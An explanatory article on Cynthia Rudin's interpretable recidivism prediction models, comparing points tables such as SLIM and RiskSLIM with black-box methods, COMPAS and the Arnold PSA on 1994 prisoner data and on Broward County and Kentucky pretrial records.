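# Cynthia Rudin's interpretable recidivism models and the Broward County and Kentucky data

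## Predicting recidivism and the tools that courts use

Recidivism is a new offence within a set period, which researchers measure by a new arrest, charge or conviction. Many American courts try to predict it with a risk assessment tool, a formula that turns facts about a person into a score for the risk of reoffending. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that decisions as serious as jail or release call for an interpretable model, one that people can read directly to see how the inputs produce the prediction. She thinks courts should not use a black-box model, one whose formula is secret or too complicated to follow, and rely on someone to explain it afterwards. She and her co-authors tested in two studies whether interpretable models are less accurate. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) used records of prisoners whom 15 US states released in 1994 for *Interpretable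 Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, which a statistics journal published in 2017. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and in Kentucky for *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, which a journal published in 2022.

Only the 2022 study, by Wang and colleagues, used the Broward and Kentucky data. It examined people at the pretrial stage, whereas the 2017 study examined people leaving prison in 15 states, including Florida but not Kentucky. The 2022 study is also the only one of the two that compares its models with tools courts were already using, namely COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

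### Why Rudin wants models that people can read

Analysts usually explain a black box post hoc, by fitting a simpler second model to its outputs and interpreting that model instead. Wang and colleagues reject such explanations for recidivism prediction because the second model only imitates the first and may use a variable that the black box does not. Anyone who trusts the explanation would then be wrong about what the tool does. Rudin had already argued against such explanations in a 2019 article whose title begins "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models".

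A readable model also lets a defendant check whether the clerk entered the right number of prior arrests and see how a mistake changed the score. A judge who knows something that the database lacks can weigh it against the factors in the model. If a table gives two points for an earlier jail sentence, the judge has at least a rough guide to how much the new fact might count.

The case for interpretable models would be weaker if black boxes predicted much better, because courts would have to accept more wrong decisions in exchange for a model they could read. But Zeng and colleagues found that many quite different methods reach about the same accuracy on recidivism data. This suggests that a large class of nearly equally good models exists, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. A class that large may well contain a model simple enough to read, though this is not guaranteed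 and the search is computationally hard. By August 2017, Rudin thought such models had been found. "We've got good risk predictors that are not black boxes," she said in Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software*.

Unlike some critics, Rudin does not want courts to give up risk assessment altogether. These critics point out that the tools use arrest records, which carry the racial bias of policing into the score. Wang and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that bail and sentencing guidelines use the same records, and that a judge without a tool relies on intuition, which has done worse than statistical models in studies going back decades. Their reply is fair, but it only supports using risk scores over unaided judgment, and leaves open whether courts should detain people based on a prediction at all.

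### What the scores are for, and a century of points tables

Before trial, a judge may consult a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant and on what conditions. Parole boards use scores to decide on early release. Supervising agencies use them to decide how closely to watch someone, how to respond to a violation, and whom to offer treatment and other services.

The role of scores in sentencing is harder to determine. Wang and colleagues call it minor, on the principle that punishment should be based on past crimes, but that seems to be an understatement. Duke Today counted at least ten states where such tools were a formal part of sentencing, and Zeng and colleagues note that the federal sentencing guidelines require the Criminal History Category, a measure that predicts recidivism.

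The points table, a short list of factors with whole-number points to add up, dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published one for parole. Parole researchers of that decade used age, race, prior offences, employment, school grades and neighbourhood. Later tables include the Salient Factor Score, also for parole, and Pennsylvania's Offense Gravity Score. Their makers mostly started with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. They then dropped some inputs and rounded the weights by hand until the table was short enough to use. Zeng and colleagues call this heuristic. Their method searches directly for a short whole-number table that predicts well, so it needs no rounding. They also object to the arbitrary cut-offs that sort predicted probabilities into low, medium and high risk, because these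 make it hard to assess a tool's accuracy.

Criminologists had been arguing about whether the old methods were good enough. In 2013 Richard Berk and Justin Bleich argued that courts need modern machine learning because it predicts substantially better. Berk had worked with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and are impossible to follow by eye. Nikolaj Tollenaar and Peter van der Heijden concluded in the same year that the newer methods offer no real advantage over logistic regression. Their conclusion assumes that an analyst has prepared the inputs well, which may explain much of the disagreement. A random forest can detect that risk drops sharply after a certain age, while an analyst has to specify that threshold for a regression.

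Zeng and colleagues argue that the best prediction method depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for a given decision, and that a comparison therefore has to cover the whole range of possible trade-offs.

### COMPAS and the Arnold PSA

Northpointe created COMPAS, or Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents it as part of the firm's Northpointe Suite. COMPAS gives separate scores for general recidivism, violent recidivism and failure to appear in court, each a whole number from 1 to 10. Its inputs come from a pool of 137 variables, including criminal history, schooling, work and substance abuse. According to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Council on Offender Reentry Meeting*, a record from March 2017, staff fill in one part from official files and another in an interview, and the offender answers a third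 part on paper. The company publishes guidelines for practitioners but keeps the exact formula secret, which has brought legal challenges. Broward County used COMPAS before trial, although its makers seem to have developed the two recidivism scores on people on parole. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) alleged that these two scores were racially biased.

The PSA comes from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, formerly the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, and courts can use it for free. Its developers worked from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, the organisation that trains courts to use the tool. The PSA uses nine facts about age, the current charge, criminal history and missed court dates, and requires no interview. It produces a failure-to-appear score and a new-crime score (NCA), both from 1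 to 6, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime (NVCA). NCA originally stood for "New Criminal Activity", but APPR's *How the PSA Works* now spells it out as "New Criminal Arrest", which is more accurate because the tool predicts arrests.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) set out the whole formula. These are the NCA points, as Wang and colleagues reproduce them:

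| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| 22 or younger at the current arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor (lesser offence) conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony (serious offence) conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Failures to appear in court in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
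| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

The raw total runs from 0 to 13. A second table converts it: 0 becomes 1, 1–2 becomes 2, 3–4 becomes 3, 5–6 becomes 4, 7–8 becomes 5, and 9–13 becomes 6.

Anyone can calculate a PSA score by hand, which nobody outside the company can do for COMPAS. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and one prior misdemeanor conviction gets 2 points for age, 3 for the charge and 1 for the conviction. The raw score of 6 converts to 4 on the six-point scale. Two years later, the same record would give a raw score of 4 and a scaled score of 3, because the age points would no longer apply. The violence flag has its own points and a threshold of four. This defendant gets one point for the pending charge and one for the conviction, so the flag is not raised. If the current offence were violent, two more points would raise it.

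### Where courts use them now

APPR reports that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide, that many counties elsewhere have adopted it too, and that it is used for hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. Local evaluations continue, including the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* (2025) and JSP's *Evidence to Move Forward* (2026), which covers Multnomah County, Oregon.

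Kentucky's practice is the most relevant here because the 2022 study uses the state's data. *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) describes a pretrial service that covers all 120 counties and has specialists who compute the PSA. Staff must first check whether a defendant qualifies for release without a judge, which the state's Supreme Court allows for low- and moderate-risk people charged with nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors. In every other case, staff call a judge within 24 hours of booking, who receives the risk scores, charges, and criminal history. APPR maintains that the final decision always lies with the judge, but in Kentucky that is true only of cases that reach one, because the score also helps determine who is released without a judge.

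The evidence on who uses COMPAS is older. Wang and colleagues named Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin, Wyoming and New Mexico among its users, but it is uncertain how many courts there still relied on it in 2026. Lists by state are also imprecise, because counties often choose their own tools. Volusia County, Florida, for example, has used the PSA since January 2016, according to its *FY2025 Pretrial Services Annual Report*. An undated survey, *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, found that 11 whole states and 178 additional counties used one of the common national tools before trial. These tools include the PSA and COMPAS.

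### How to tell whether a score predicts well

Suppose nine people are released, each with a score from 1 to 6. Four reoffend, with scores of 6, 5, 4 and 2. The five who do not reoffend have scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. If a court predicts that anyone scoring 4 or more will reoffend, it correctly identifies three of the four reoffenders, a true positive rate (TPR) of 75%. It also wrongly flags one of the other five, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2 raises the TPR to 100% and the FPR to 60%.

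The right threshold for predicting that someone will reoffend depends on the decision. A false positive may keep a defendant in jail for weeks, while in a treatment programme it takes a place that someone else could have used. Zeng and colleagues, whose models give only a yes or no, therefore built separate models for different trade-offs, such as the highest true positive rate available with a false positive rate of at most 30%.

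For models that output a graded score, Wang and colleagues use the AUC, which needs no bar. The AUC is the chance that a random person who reoffends has a higher score than a random person who does not, with ties counting half. In the example above, the four people who reoffended and the five who did not form 20 such pairs. The two reoffenders who scored 6 and 5 outscore all five non-reoffenders, which gives 10 points. The one who scored 4 outscores four and ties with one, for 4.5 points, and the one who scored 2 outscores two and ties with one, for 2.5. The total is 17 out of 20, an AUC of 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. (AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible bar.) Coarse scales produce many ties, and Wang and colleagues found that the PSA's six-point version predicted slightly worse than the raw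 points. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, doubling every score would leave it unchanged, and a judge cannot use it to learn how likely a person with a score of 4 is to reoffend.

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a misleading measure when the outcome is rare. About 0.7% of the prisoners in the 2017 study were arrested for a killing within three years, so a model that predicts "no" for everyone is 99.3% accurate, with a TPR of zero. A model that found half of the roughly 240 such people among some 34,000 prisoners, with 1,000 false alarms, would be only about 97% accurate, even though it, unlike the first model, would help distinguish higher-risk prisoners from the rest. The same problem applies to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' statement that COMPAS is correct about 70–73% of the time. If 30% of the people assessed reoffend, predicting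 "no" for all of them is also 70% accurate.

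## The 2017 study: points tables learned from 15 states

The 2017 study used a single federal database. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Department of Justice, took a random sample of 38,624 prisoners whom 15 states released in 1994 and recorded their arrests over the next three years. The population it sampled made up about two-thirds of all releases from American prisons that year. Zeng and colleagues kept 33,796 of these prisoners after excluding those who died within the three years, those with sentences of under a year, and unusual releases such as escapes and transfers.

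The researchers derived 48 yes-or-no inputs from each prisoner's record of arrests and prosecutions. These cover sex, age at release, age at first arrest and first confinement, time served, misconduct in prison, alcohol and drug abuse, and the number and type of earlier arrests. They left out race because including it would rule the models out for uses such as sentencing. Each of the six outcomes is a new arrest within three years: for any offence (59.0% of prisoners), a drug offence (20.0%), general violence such as robbery or aggravated assault (19.1%), domestic violence (3.5%), sexual violence (3.0%) and fatal violence (0.7%).

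The researchers acknowledge flaws in the data. The records don't show whether a prisoner finished high school or went to college, and they have nothing on employment, family history, prison visitors or re-entry programmes. The database does include drug treatment, but the researchers excluded it because fewer than 14% of prisoners have a valid entry. These gaps affect the comparison between models as well as the accuracy of each one, since a black-box model can outperform a points table only if the data contain patterns that the table misses.

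### How SLIM learns a table

The Supersparse Linear Integer Model (SLIM) gives each input a whole number of points, zero for most of them, and predicts an arrest if a person's total exceeds a threshold. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2013) first described it, with a small table for predicting violent crime among young people who had grown up in care. The table added 9 points for past weapon use, subtracted 10 for past petty theft and 9 for ever having had a job, and predicted violence if the total exceeded 1. Readers can see from the table that past petty theft lowers a person's score, and can question whether it should.

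To find a table, SLIM searches for the points and threshold that make this quantity as small as possible:

(W⁺ × missed arrests + W⁻ × false alarms) / N + C₀ × number of inputs used + ε × sum of the sizes of the points

N is the number of people in the training data. W⁺ is the weight on missed arrests and W⁻ is the weight on false alarms, and they add up to 2. If both are 1, the first term is the ordinary error rate. If W⁺ is 1.5 and W⁻ is 0.5, a missed arrest counts three times as much as a false alarm, and SLIM produces a table that flags more people.

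C₀ is a penalty for each input in the table. A user could set it high enough to trade some accuracy for a shorter table, but Zeng and colleagues set it so low that removing all 48 inputs would not make up for one extra mistake, so in their study it only affects the choice between equally accurate tables. An even smaller penalty, ε, means that SLIM selects smaller points among tables that give the same predictions. As Rudin and Ustun explain in *Optimized Scoring Systems*, SLIM would never produce a table with 10, 10, 20, 10 and 40 points where 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4 would do.

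The tables are short mainly because of hard limits. A table may use at most eight inputs, a limit based on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 article on how much people can hold in mind. Points must lie between -10 and 10, and the threshold between -100 and 100.

The whole-number points make the search hard. In a logistic regression, a slight change to a weight changes the fit slightly, so software can keep adjusting the weights in whichever direction improves the fit. SLIM's count of mistakes changes in jumps, and its points cannot take values between whole numbers. Every important unknown is a whole number or a yes-or-no choice, such as whether an input is in the table, which makes this an integer program. There are about 10¹⁹ ways to choose eight of the 48 inputs and give each some points. A commercial solver, CPLEX, avoids trying them all by working out the fewest mistakes any table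 in a group could make, and discarding the group if a table already found does better. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Two shortcuts made the problem manageable. The first merges identical rows. Many prisoners have the same 48 answers, and any table gives them the same prediction, so the solver can handle them as one row with a count. If 30 prisoners share a row, and 20 had a new arrest while 10 did not, every possible table gets at least 10 of them wrong. This minimum lets the solver discard bad families sooner. The second shortcut, called polishing, takes a table the solver has found, keeps its inputs and looks only for better points. This takes seconds because five yes-or-no inputs allow only 32 combinations of answers, or 64 once each is split by outcome.

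The older method was to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The strongest input then counts no more than the next two, and the other three are dropped, although together they carried some information. The penalty used to limit the number of inputs also distorts the weights before rounding, by shrinking those that remain. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), from outside Rudin's group, also describes rounding as ad hoc and worse in practice.

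### The table for any arrest

This is the table that SLIM produced for a new arrest of any kind:

| Fact about the prisoner | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 2 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 2 |
| Prior arrest for a misdemeanor | 1 |
| No prior arrests | -1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | -1 |
| **Predict an arrest if the total exceeds** | **1** |

Prior arrests exclude the one that led to the prison term, so a prisoner can have none. A 22-year-old with six prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanor, scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and the table predicts an arrest. A 45-year-old with five prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanor, scores 2 + 1 - 1 = 2, and the table again predicts an arrest. If none of the five were for a misdemeanor, the score would be 1 and the table would predict no arrest.

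The table reduces to a short rule. It predicts an arrest for anyone aged 18 to 24 with at least one prior arrest, and for anyone with five or more prior arrests, except people aged 40 or over with no misdemeanor arrest. The misdemeanor row therefore matters only for people aged 40 or over with five or more prior arrests. Oddly, a 17-year-old with three prior arrests gets at most 1 point and a prediction of no arrest, although 84% of prisoners released at 17 or younger had a new arrest. The sample contains too few prisoners that young to affect the count of mistakes.

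On prisoners whose data SLIM had not used to build the table, the table had a true positive rate of 76.6% and a false positive rate of 44.5%. It would wrongly predict a new arrest for 44 or 45 of every 100 people who had none in the three years, and would miss about 23 of every 100 who had one. Because 59% of all prisoners had a new arrest, these rates imply that about 71% of the people it flags had one. Zeng and colleagues suggest such tables for screening and say sentencing would need a different balance of errors.

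The 2017 study sets SLIM's table beside a five-input model made with Lasso, a form of penalised logistic regression, which has a true positive rate of 70.9% and a false positive rate of 43.8%. The Lasso model's weights mean that it predicts a new arrest for everyone with five or more prior arrests and for no one else, whatever the other four inputs are. SLIM's table therefore finds about six more of every 100 people who go on to a new arrest than that single question does, and raises about one more false alarm per 100 people who do not. The improvement is worth having, but the comparison also suggests that much of what can be predicted about recidivism comes from the number of prior arrests.

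The authors describe some other tables loosely. They say that the sexual violence table in effect flags people if and only if they have a history of sexual crimes. A prior arrest for sexual violence adds 3 points, but arrests for several types of crime subtract 1, and a total of 2 does not exceed the table's threshold, so someone with such a history can go unflagged. Only prisoners with a prior arrest for sexual violence can pass the threshold, and the list of inputs puts them at 3% of prisoners, yet the table's published false positive rate is 17.7%, so one of those numbers must be wrong.

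### Nine methods on six outcomes

The main experiment compared SLIM with eight common methods. CART, C5.0 trees and C5.0 rules produce trees or lists of rules that people can in principle read. Lasso and ridge are penalised logistic regressions. Random forests, support vector machines and boosting (which adds up many small trees) are black boxes. The authors ran all nine methods on all six outcomes with 19 weightings of the two errors, which gave 1,026 models. They trained every model on two-thirds of the prisoners and tested it on the other third.

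These are the test AUCs for SLIM and five of the others:

| New arrest for | SLIM | Ridge | Boosting | Random forest | C5.0 trees | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Drugs | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| General violence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Domestic violence | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
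| Sexual violence | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Fatal violence | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SLIM comes within 0.02 of the best method on five of the six outcomes. On fatal violence it scores 0.62 against 0.70, but the size of that gap is uncertain because the test third contains only about 80 people with such an arrest. In cross-validation, which tested on five different slices of the training data in turn, the figures were 0.65 and 0.67. Even a much better model might be of little use here. SLIM's printed table for fatal violence finds 55.4% of the cases with a false positive rate of 35.5%, so about one in 90 of the people it flags had an arrest for a killing.

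The AUC for SLIM covers a family of 19 tables, one for each weighting, but a court would use only one of them. Rudin and Ustun also fitted a single table to the same database with RiskSLIM, a later version of SLIM whose points convert into a probability. That table's AUC in cross-validation was 0.697.

CART and C5.0 trees did badly on every outcome except the first. For the rarest outcomes, they almost always predicted "no" for everybody, however heavily Zeng and colleagues penalised missed arrests. Zeng and colleagues blame the greedy way these methods grow a tree, choosing the best split at each step without looking ahead, and think better-optimised trees might not have the problem. The random forest results fit this explanation, since random forests also use greedy trees and their AUC fell to 0.54 and 0.50 on the two rarest outcomes. The single trees therefore did not do badly because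 they were readable. Rudin and Ustun conclude that a vendor who beats CART, a method designed for the computers of 1984, has not shown that courts need a black box.

SLIM's main advantage over Lasso is that its models are shorter. Without a size limit, Lasso matches or beats SLIM on all six outcomes, but its model for drug arrests has 25 inputs with decimal weights. When Lasso is limited to eight inputs, it ties with SLIM on sexual violence and scores up to 0.03 lower on the other outcomes.

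### Why so many models tie

Methods as different as ridge regression, boosting and SLIM all score 0.72 or 0.73 when predicting any arrest. Zeng and colleagues see this as an example of the Rashomon effect. The limit therefore probably lies in the data, and they suggest that no model may be able to do substantially better with these inputs.

Overlap between the inputs helps explain the tie. Someone with five prior arrests has usually been to jail and often has a misdemeanor arrest too, so a model can perform almost as well after replacing one of these facts with another. For example, the Rudin and Ustun table from RiskSLIM shares three rows with SLIM's arrest table (five or more prior arrests, aged 18 to 24, aged 40 or over), but replaces the other two with "two or more prior arrests" and "prior arrest for a local ordinance".

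Having many models with nearly equal accuracy helps Rudin's case, but it is less reassuring for the person being scored, because models with similar overall error rates can disagree about individuals. SLIM's table predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior arrests will be arrested again, while the Lasso model predicts no arrest, and accuracy gives a court little reason to choose one model over the other.

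The tie also depends partly on how the authors prepared the data. They turned age and arrest counts into yes-or-no bands, which suits a points table but removes detail that the black boxes could use. In an appendix, they gave the other methods the original numbers. The best AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.75 for any arrest and from 0.70 to 0.74 for fatal violence, but fell for some outcomes. They call the differences minor, which is fair for most outcomes, but the gap between SLIM and the best black box for any arrest grows from 0.01 to 0.03.

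### What the comparison leaves out

No tool that courts actually use appears in the experiment. Rudin and Ustun write that the results call into question "the necessity of tools like COMPAS", but they did not run COMPAS on these prisoners. What the study does show is that general-purpose black-box methods gain little over a short table on this data, and a commercial tool with interview answers among its inputs might have more to work with. (They also cite separate work on COMPAS data from Florida, by Elaine Angelino and colleagues.)

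Zeng and colleagues did not compare error rates between racial groups. They found that adding race as an input barely changed the accuracy of the other eight methods. They also found that the existing inputs predict a prisoner's race much better than chance, though far from perfectly, so leaving race out of a table does not remove all information about it.

The prisoners were released in 1994, and the third of the data used for testing comes from the same states and year as the training data, so the results cannot show how well a table would work decades later or in another state. SLIM also predicts only yes or no, so someone who barely passes the threshold gets the same prediction as someone with the maximum score.

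The authors gave the solver four hours for each search, kept 500 candidate tables from each, and polished them all, which meant solving 342,000 small integer programs. They found the total training time comparable to that of random forests or boosting, but far longer than that of a plain regression. They report proofs of optimality only for the polishing step, so their description of the tables as "fully optimized" may be slightly too strong.

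### Faster ways to learn a table

RiskSLIM was quicker, taking 20 minutes on 22,530 of the 1994 prisoners, but it slowed down with more inputs. When Liu and colleagues, a group that includes Rudin, tried it on Broward County data with 134 yes-or-no inputs, it reached a 15-minute limit whenever the table had more than two of them. Their method, FasterRisk, took under five minutes on every dataset they tried, including Dutch recidivism records with 2,024 inputs. It usually had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM, even when RiskSLIM had an hour.

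FasterRisk is fast because it returns to rounding, but it rounds more carefully. It starts with a regression limited to a few inputs, without the penalty that shrinks the weights. It then swaps inputs one at a time to collect other models that fit nearly as well. It multiplies each model's weights by various numbers, then rounds them one by one so that each step can make up for the errors of the last. Multiplying by 3 would turn the weights in the earlier example into 4.35, 2.61, 2.49, 1.41, 0.69 and 0.45, which round to 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. This preserves far more of the original pattern than rounding the weights directly, which gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

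FasterRisk makes practical use of the Rashomon effect by giving the user a set of tables, so a court could reject one with an objectionable row and choose another that predicts about as well. But it lacks a guarantee that Rudin and Ustun had valued highly. Running an integer program to completion proves that no better table exists within the limits. FasterRisk can bound the loss from rounding, but its search assumes that a good table with five inputs contains a good one with four, so it may miss good tables that break this pattern.

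Exact methods have continued to develop alongside it, although *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) notes that solvers still handle logistic models less well than ordinary least-squares regression. Recent work has mostly changed the solver's objective. In *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026), Shiina, Ikeda and Takano maximise a lower bound on the AUC, because the AUC itself changes in jumps. They also limit the number of questions instead of the number of rows. SLIM's arrest table has only three questions by that count, because two of its rows concern age and two concern the number of arrests. Their computations took a few minutes at most.

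The 19 weightings were needed because the acceptable number of false alarms depends on the decision. Chi and Birbil (2026) address the same problem in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*. They score a table by its net benefit, which is the share of people it correctly flags minus a penalty for those it wrongly flags. The penalty depends on how high a risk must be before someone acts on it. If that level is 20%, a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correct flag (0.2 divided by 0.8). Their method adds up the net benefit over several such levels and learns one set of points with a separate cut-off for each level, whereas SLIM needed a new table each time. The exact problem is still hard to solve, so they offer an approximate search for large datasets.

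Medicine also uses points tables. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language-model agents to build them and compares this approach with other methods, including RiskSLIM and FasterRisk.

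## The 2022 study: accuracy in Broward County and Kentucky

Wang and colleagues addressed two gaps in the 2017 study by building models that output a probability of reoffending and comparing them with COMPAS and the PSA.

### The two sets of records

Broward County scored 11,757 people with COMPAS before trial in 2013 and 2014, and ProPublica, the news organisation that published *Machine Bias*, released their records. Wang and colleagues used only the 1,954 people whose PSA scores they could also calculate, about one in six. Their Kentucky data cover 250,778 people and combine pretrial interviews with court files. Kentucky's records already contained PSA scores but no COMPAS scores, so the study could test COMPAS only in Broward.

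The authors predicted six types of new charge over two periods, which makes twelve problems. They started the clock at the current charge, or at release if the person went to prison for it. Pretrial periods last 109 days on average in Kentucky but can run to three or four years, and the authors fixed the periods so that a person's score would not depend on how slow the local courts are. These are the shares of people who reoffended:

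| New charge | Broward, two years | Broward, six months | Kentucky, two years | Kentucky, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45.5% | 21.8% | 20.4% | 5.7% |
| Violent | 21.0% | 8.4% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Drug | 9.3% | 4.0% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Property | 9.0% | 5.0% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Felony | 17.6% | 8.9% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Misdemeanor | 27.2% | 12.5% | 15.6% | 3.9% |

In Broward any new charge counts as recidivism, while in Kentucky a new charge counts only if it led to a conviction. (The paper's summary gives the conviction definition as if it applied to both.) The inputs differ in the same way, since a prior arrest in Kentucky counts only if at least one of its charges ended in a conviction. The authors therefore warn against comparing a model's accuracy between the two places.

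The Broward data also include few cases of some outcomes. Only about 78 people had a new drug charge within six months, so a test set made from a fifth of the data contains about 16 of them.

### How the models reach a probability

Three of the interpretable models work like a logistic regression. They add a contribution from each fact to a constant and convert the total t into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(-t)). A total of 0 gives 50%, and higher totals give higher probabilities. The models differ in what the contributions may look like. (The fourth interpretable method in the study is CART, the decision tree from the 2017 comparison.)

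RiskSLIM searches for a short points table much as SLIM does, but instead of counting mistakes, it penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was. According to *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), the method comes with a certificate that its table is optimal. Wang and colleagues had to take shortcuts, first using a penalised logistic regression to cut the candidate facts to between 12 and 20, then accepting a table once the solver had shown it to be within 5% of the best possible. The certificate therefore covers only tables built from the facts that the regression kept.

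Additive Stumps is a penalised logistic regression on many yes-or-no thresholds, or stumps, such as "two or more prior arrests" and "three or more prior arrests". The thresholds build on each other, so each input's contribution rises in steps. The authors limited each model to 15 original inputs so that a reader would have at most 15 plots to examine. Their Kentucky model for any new charge within two years has 28 stumps on 14 inputs. In this model, the second prior arrest adds 0.68 to the total, the third 0.35, the fourth 0.23 and the fifth 0.12, for a combined 1.38. Being 20 or younger adds only 0.31 compared with being over 47.

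A judge should not take this model's output as a literal chance of reoffending. Wang and colleagues trained it with weights that treat reoffending and not reoffending as equally common, which pushes the probabilities up. In their 2022 table, even the lowest possible total converts to 21%, although only 20.4% of Kentucky defendants reoffended. This doesn't harm the AUC, and lowering the constant would largely correct the probabilities, but a court would need to do that before taking them literally.

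The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) learns a curve for each input. It starts with flat curves and cycles through the inputs many times. At each step, it fits a very small tree to the remaining errors using one input and adds a fraction of the result to that input's curve. It then adds a few surfaces for pairs of inputs. An expert can plot and edit each curve. However, an EBM may use every input in the data, its curves can rise and fall where one would expect a steady rise, and nobody could work out a score from it by hand.

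### Two tables with three rows

These are RiskSLIM's tables for any new charge within two years. Each row is worth one point:

| Broward County | Kentucky |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under at the current charge | Two or more prior arrests |
| Four or more prior misdemeanor charges | Three or more prior arrests |
| Any charge in the last three years | Five or more prior arrests |

Both tables convert scores to probabilities with the same formula, 1/(1 + exp(2 - score)). A score of 0 gives about 12%, 1 gives 27%, 2 gives 50% and 3 gives 73%.

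In Broward, a 28-year-old whose only earlier charge was last year scores 2, for a probability of 50%. A 35-year-old with the same record scores 1, for 27%. All three rows of the Kentucky table use only the number of prior arrests, so age and the type of charge don't affect the result. The probability is 12% for someone with no prior arrests or one, 27% for two, 50% for three or four, and 73% for five or more. This is close to the 2017 finding that asking whether someone has five or more prior arrests captures much of what can be predicted.

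RiskSLIM's Kentucky tables were stable. Wang and colleagues trained each model five times on different parts of the data. RiskSLIM produced the same table all five times for violent and drug charges within two years, and four times out of five for the other two-year prediction problems. Any two runs shared three-quarters of their training data, so the agreement is somewhat less impressive.

### How accurate the models are

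The authors split each dataset into fifths, trained on four and tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until each fifth had served as the test. These are the average AUCs for any new charge within two years, with the standard deviation over the five tests in brackets:

| Model | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (ridge) | 0.670 (0.021) | 0.745 (0.004) |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.670 (0.020) | 0.746 (0.004) |
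| Random forest | 0.658 (0.027) | 0.753 (0.003) |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.655 (0.022) | 0.759 (0.003) |
| EBM | 0.664 (0.027) | 0.751 (0.004) |
| Additive Stumps | 0.651 (0.020) | 0.748 (0.004) |
| CART | 0.613 (0.025) | 0.746 (0.003) |
| RiskSLIM | 0.624 (0.022) | 0.708 (0.003) |
| COMPAS | 0.631 (0.019) | not available |
| PSA | 0.605 (0.022) | 0.711 (0.004) |

In Broward, ridge regression ties for the top score with another model that adds up weighted inputs. The paper classes both as non-interpretable because they may use too many inputs to follow. That is debatable, since it counts EBM as interpretable even though EBM may also use every input. The real black boxes, random forest and XGBoost, both score slightly below EBM. Rudin's case for interpretable models is therefore, if anything, stronger on this problem than the paper's labels make it appear.

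Small differences in accuracy in Broward mean little, though. The authors ran a second round using only the inputs that both places record, and RiskSLIM's AUC for drug charges within six months rose from 0.650 to 0.719, even though it had fewer inputs to choose from. That increase is mostly noise, since the change to the inputs was minor.

The difference between the models is clearer in Kentucky's larger dataset, where XGBoost scores highest on all twelve problems. The best interpretable model scores 0.007 to 0.009 lower on the two-year problems and 0.004 to 0.015 lower on the six-month ones. XGBoost's standard deviations on the two-year problems run from 0.001 to 0.005, and for felonies it scores 0.784 against EBM's 0.776, each with a standard deviation of 0.001. These figures do not support Wang and colleagues' description of the differences as smaller than the uncertainty. The black box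 is slightly more accurate in Kentucky. Given 1,000 pairs of one person who reoffends and one who does not, it would correctly rank the reoffender as higher risk in about eight more pairs than EBM, which seems too small a gain to justify giving up a model that people can inspect.

RiskSLIM gives up considerably more. These are the AUCs for the other two-year problems, where "best baseline" means the best of the five models that the paper calls non-interpretable:

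| New charge | Broward: best baseline | EBM | RiskSLIM | Kentucky: best baseline | EBM | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 0.676 | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.744 |
| Drug | 0.733 | 0.685 | 0.697 | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.708 |
| Property | 0.733 | 0.736 | 0.717 | 0.806 | 0.798 | 0.761 |
| Felony | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.590 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.757 |
| Misdemeanor | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.579 | 0.744 | 0.735 | 0.701 |

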